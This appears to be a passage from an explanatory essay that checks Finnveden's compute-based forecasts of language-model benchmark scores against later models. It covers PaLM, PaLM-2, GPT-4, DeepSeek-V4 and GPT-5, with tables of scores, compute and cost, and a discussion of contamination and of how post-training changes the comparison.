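The last condition is that the model hasn't already seen the questions. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues removed every question that might have been in GPT-3's training data and compared the score on the rest with the original score. More than half of the questions were suspect in a quarter of the benchmarks, but removing them hardly changed most scores. The researchers flagged six groups of benchmarks for a closer look, including word scrambling, the pronoun questions known as Winograd schemas, and DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark whose questions often require arithmetic.

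Benchmark questions are more likely to leak into training data as the benchmark ages. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found overlaps with web text for 12.4% of the questions in HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short scene, up 8.3 percentage points in three years. The overlap was only 1.1% for WinoGrande, a set of pronoun questions that people wrote from scratch. Overlap grew fastest for benchmarks taken from real exams, such as the science questions in ARC. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the problem has recently become much worse and now affects base models, which have only been pretrained. A high score on an old benchmark therefore means less for a model from 2026 than it did for GPT-3.

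### PaLM

Google presented PaLM in April 2022. It has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) uses the sigmoids Finnveden had already fitted to the GPT-3 models, so PaLM's scores didn't influence the prediction. Google didn't report a loss he could use, so he inferred one from PaLM's size and data with Kaplan's scaling laws.

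PaLM's average score was right on the curve, though the categories differed:

| Compared with the curve | Categories |
|---|---|
| Above | SuperGLUE |
| On it | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension |
| Below | Cloze and completion, Winograd, question answering |

PaLM also did much better than GPT-3 on ANLI, where scores had to start rising if Finnveden's average was ever to approach its maximum.

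Finnveden didn't rely much on the average, because the category weights are arbitrary. He also pointed out that PaLM came two years after GPT-3 and that its developers claimed to have improved the training method. With better methods, PaLM should have scored above a curve based on GPT-3, so it was slightly disappointing that it only matched the curve.

The way Finnveden placed PaLM on the graph may have had the opposite effect. He used GPT-3's measured loss, which was slightly worse than the scaling laws predicted, but he estimated PaLM's loss from the laws alone. If PaLM's loss was also worse than predicted, its scores were better than the curve predicts for its true loss.

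### PaLM-2 and GPT-4

By May 2023, developers had become more secretive. Google published neither the size of PaLM-2 nor the amount of its training text, so Finnveden used leaked figures from CNBC of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. These figures are consistent with a passage Willison quotes from Google's technical report, which describes the largest PaLM-2 model as smaller than PaLM but trained with more compute.

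The leaked figures imply 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 23 times GPT-3's compute. They also imply about 11 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20, so Finnveden considered a range of equivalent compute. A compute-optimal model trained on the same 3.6 trillion tokens would have 180 billion parameters and use 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the lower end of the range. One with 340 billion parameters would train on 6.8 trillion tokens and use 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the upper end.

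Google had tested PaLM-2 with one example per prompt, so Finnveden redrew the graph using the older models' one-example scores. PaLM-2's average was slightly above the trend if the lower compute figure was right and slightly below it if the higher one was. The test therefore gave no reason to reject the curve, but it was too imprecise to detect a twofold error in compute.

For GPT-4, Finnveden took Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times GPT-3's compute, and assumed that OpenAI had used it as efficiently as the Chinchilla law allows. OpenAI reported results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in his graphs. He fitted the curves to GPT-3 and PaLM, then added GPT-4, which did better than expected on ARC. The table shows the other three, with scores from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The normalised scores assume a maximum of 100%, which is simpler and slightly stricter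 than Finnveden's own ceilings.

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, normalised | Compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85.5 | 95.3 | 0.94 | As expected |
| WinoGrande | 81.6 | 87.5 | 0.75 | Worse |
| DROP | 64.1 | 80.9 | 0.81 | Worse |

GPT-4 was again on trend on average over the four benchmarks. Finnveden thought this might be a small underperformance, because he had expected better algorithms and fine-tuning to help. Fine-tuning could not have helped, since OpenAI used the base model for these tests. Better pretraining methods could have, so it is still puzzling, though less so, that GPT-4 did not beat the trend.

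Test questions leaking into the training data probably don't explain the three scores in the table. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a private set of HellaSwag questions and got nearly the same result (95.6%) on a second set that it had kept out of the training data. About 0.9% of WinoGrande was in the training data. The share for DROP was about 21%, but in a sample of 1,000 DROP questions, GPT-4 scored 82.8 on those that weren't in the training data and 82.5 on all of them.

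These results are encouraging for Finnveden's method, but they are not a demanding test, because GPT-4 used only about eight times as much compute as PaLM, which was already included in the fit. His forecast for near-maximum scores extends to a million times GPT-3's compute.

### When scores came close to the maximum

In March 2023, GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on HellaSwag with 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. However, its three normalised scores in the table average only 0.83. That average is consistent with Finnveden's statement that he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase in compute brought near-maximum performance.

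In 2023, Finnveden estimated that a 90% average was about one order of magnitude of compute away and 95% about three. He read these distances off the graph with only GPT-3 and PaLM, and thought that PaLM-2 and GPT-4 probably wouldn't change them much. He didn't say whether he was counting from PaLM or from GPT-4, so the next table covers both. The table assumes 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is roughly what compute costs the owner of an H100.

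| Target | Compute | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.9 to 2.8 | $25 to 200 million |
| 95% | 2.5 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.9 to 4.8 | $2.5 to 20 billion |

If 90% counts as near the maximum, Finnveden's 2020 forecast was too pessimistic. He expected that it would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and the low end of his final range of $1 to 10 billion is five times the highest cost in the first row. If the target is 95%, his final range looks about right, though the increase in compute is still a little below the five to six orders of magnitude he thought would more likely than not be enough.

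Between 2023 and 2025, the largest training runs passed through the compute range forecast for a 90% average. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. Models therefore probably reached a 90% average in those years, but the published scores cover too few of the 11 categories to determine exactly when.

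Scores from 2026 show how hard it is to measure the last few points. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The smaller one, Flash, activates 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is almost exactly PaLM's compute. The larger one, Pro, activates 49 billion and trained on 33 trillion tokens, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their base-model scores appear in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a successor:

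| Base model | Compute relative to GPT-3 | DROP | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67 times | 80.9 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 times | 88.6 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31 times | 88.7 | 88.0 |

The Flash model beat GPT-4 by almost eight points on DROP with an eighth of the compute, but scored almost ten points lower on HellaSwag, so anyone who compared them on only one of these benchmarks would badly misjudge the progress since 2023. At least part of the HellaSwag gap may come from the prompts, since DeepSeek gave its models no examples, while OpenAI used few-shot prompts.

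The Pro model used nearly four times as much compute as the Flash model and scored 0.1 points higher on DROP, which DeepSeek treats as no difference. One explanation is that no model can score much above 89 because some DROP questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. A score of 88.7 normalises to 0.99 if the ceiling is 90, and to 0.89 if it is 100. The ceiling therefore determines whether a model that cost DeepSeek perhaps $20 million to train has already reached Finnveden's target on this benchmark.

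### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Developers have meanwhile spent far more than that on their largest models. The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with estimates of cost. The cost estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses the range of H100 prices from late 2026, from owned chips to rented ones.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
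| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | $40 million |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.6 to 2 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 to 2.8 | About $200 million or more |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 to 2.8 | No estimate |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 | About $500 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 | $9 to 21 million |

The cost of GPT-4 is the amortised figure from Cottier and colleagues, who estimate that buying the hardware for that run cost $800 million.

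Most of these numbers are rough. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but the range Epoch AI infers from this is still wide, between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. For GPT-4o, Epoch AI uses an 80% interval of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

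Grok 4 is the first model in the table to pass the three orders of magnitude that Finnveden considered the minimum. At his 2020 price, its compute would have cost $2.1 billion, about four times its estimated cost. That saving comes from cheaper computation and doesn't include any gain from better training methods.

Less is known about the largest runs of 2026. In the middle of the year, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known run and estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. One more year at that pace would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An informal guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is about half that, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost $1.2 to 2.8 billion at the H100 prices used for DeepSeek. That is within Finnveden's final range. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the compute figure, which could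 easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute to continue the pattern. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, and still did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

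Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to train models that reason before they answer. After that, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because the starting amount was so small.

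Epoch AI illustrates the effect with rounded costs. A developer using the old approach might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer could get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training spending, which would reduce the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it depends on the benchmark.

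OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments take longer and cost more on a large model, good post-training data are slow to produce, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. GPT-5's low compute may therefore reflect OpenAI's deadline more than the best way to spend a training budget.

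The saving also has a limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it from there would be as expensive as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run took less.

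Other models fit the same pattern as GPT-5. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied the compute of the largest runs by 56. A forecaster who ranked these models by compute alone would have misplaced many of them.

More pretraining still helps when other things stay the same. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in eight months, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so their training methods can't have differed much. tmychow used these models to estimate how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the pretraining compute, and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. Pretraining compute remains useful for comparing models trained the same way, which is the only comparison that Finnveden's definition of GPT-N requires.

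### How post-training changes the comparison

In the cost formula, a tenfold saving from post-training would count towards f, the gain from better methods. But it would be a mistake to divide Finnveden's estimate by ten, because post-training helps much more on some tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best post-trained models at the same pretraining compute. The base models scored almost as well on tests that mostly require knowledge, but far worse on mathematics and following instructions. GPT-3's benchmarks include a lot of trivia, where post-training can add little, as well as arithmetic and DROP, where it can add much more.

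Post-training has a large effect on performance in reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times GPT-3's compute, can score 54% on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems if its post-training is good.

Instruction tuning, an older form of post-training, also makes few-shot scores harder to compare. It trains a model on many questions paired with suitable answers, so the model needs fewer examples in the prompt to answer in the way a test requires. A tuned model given no examples may beat a base model given several, even if both learned the same amount in pretraining. Finnveden's forecast is about models like the base version of GPT-4, and fewer developers now publish results for those.

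Reasoning models use extra compute to answer questions, which the training budget doesn't include. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, a direct answer of 10 tokens takes about 10¹² FLOP, while 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 10¹⁵, so two models with the same score and training cost can differ a thousandfold in the compute they use per answer. The extra compute is trivial when a developer runs a benchmark with a few thousand questions, but a billion 10,000-token answers would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain a model of that size.

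Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, makes it unclear which compute to count. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and has it write training text for a small one, which then needs only 10²⁵ FLOP. The small model's training run used a twentieth as much compute, but nobody could have produced the model with so little without the large one. Epoch AI notes that there is no settled answer to whether the larger run should be included. Developers seldom say how much they rely on distillation, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not involve a larger or more expensive model.

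Base models are changing as well. DeepSeek added text from AI agents at work to a late stage of V4's pretraining, to improve its coding. A reader of Finnveden's 2023 update suggested that models that learn from images and video may need more compute to learn the same amount about language. Part of the compute in such runs goes towards abilities that GPT-3's benchmarks don't measure, so dividing the whole training cost by progress on those benchmarks overstates the cost of that progress.
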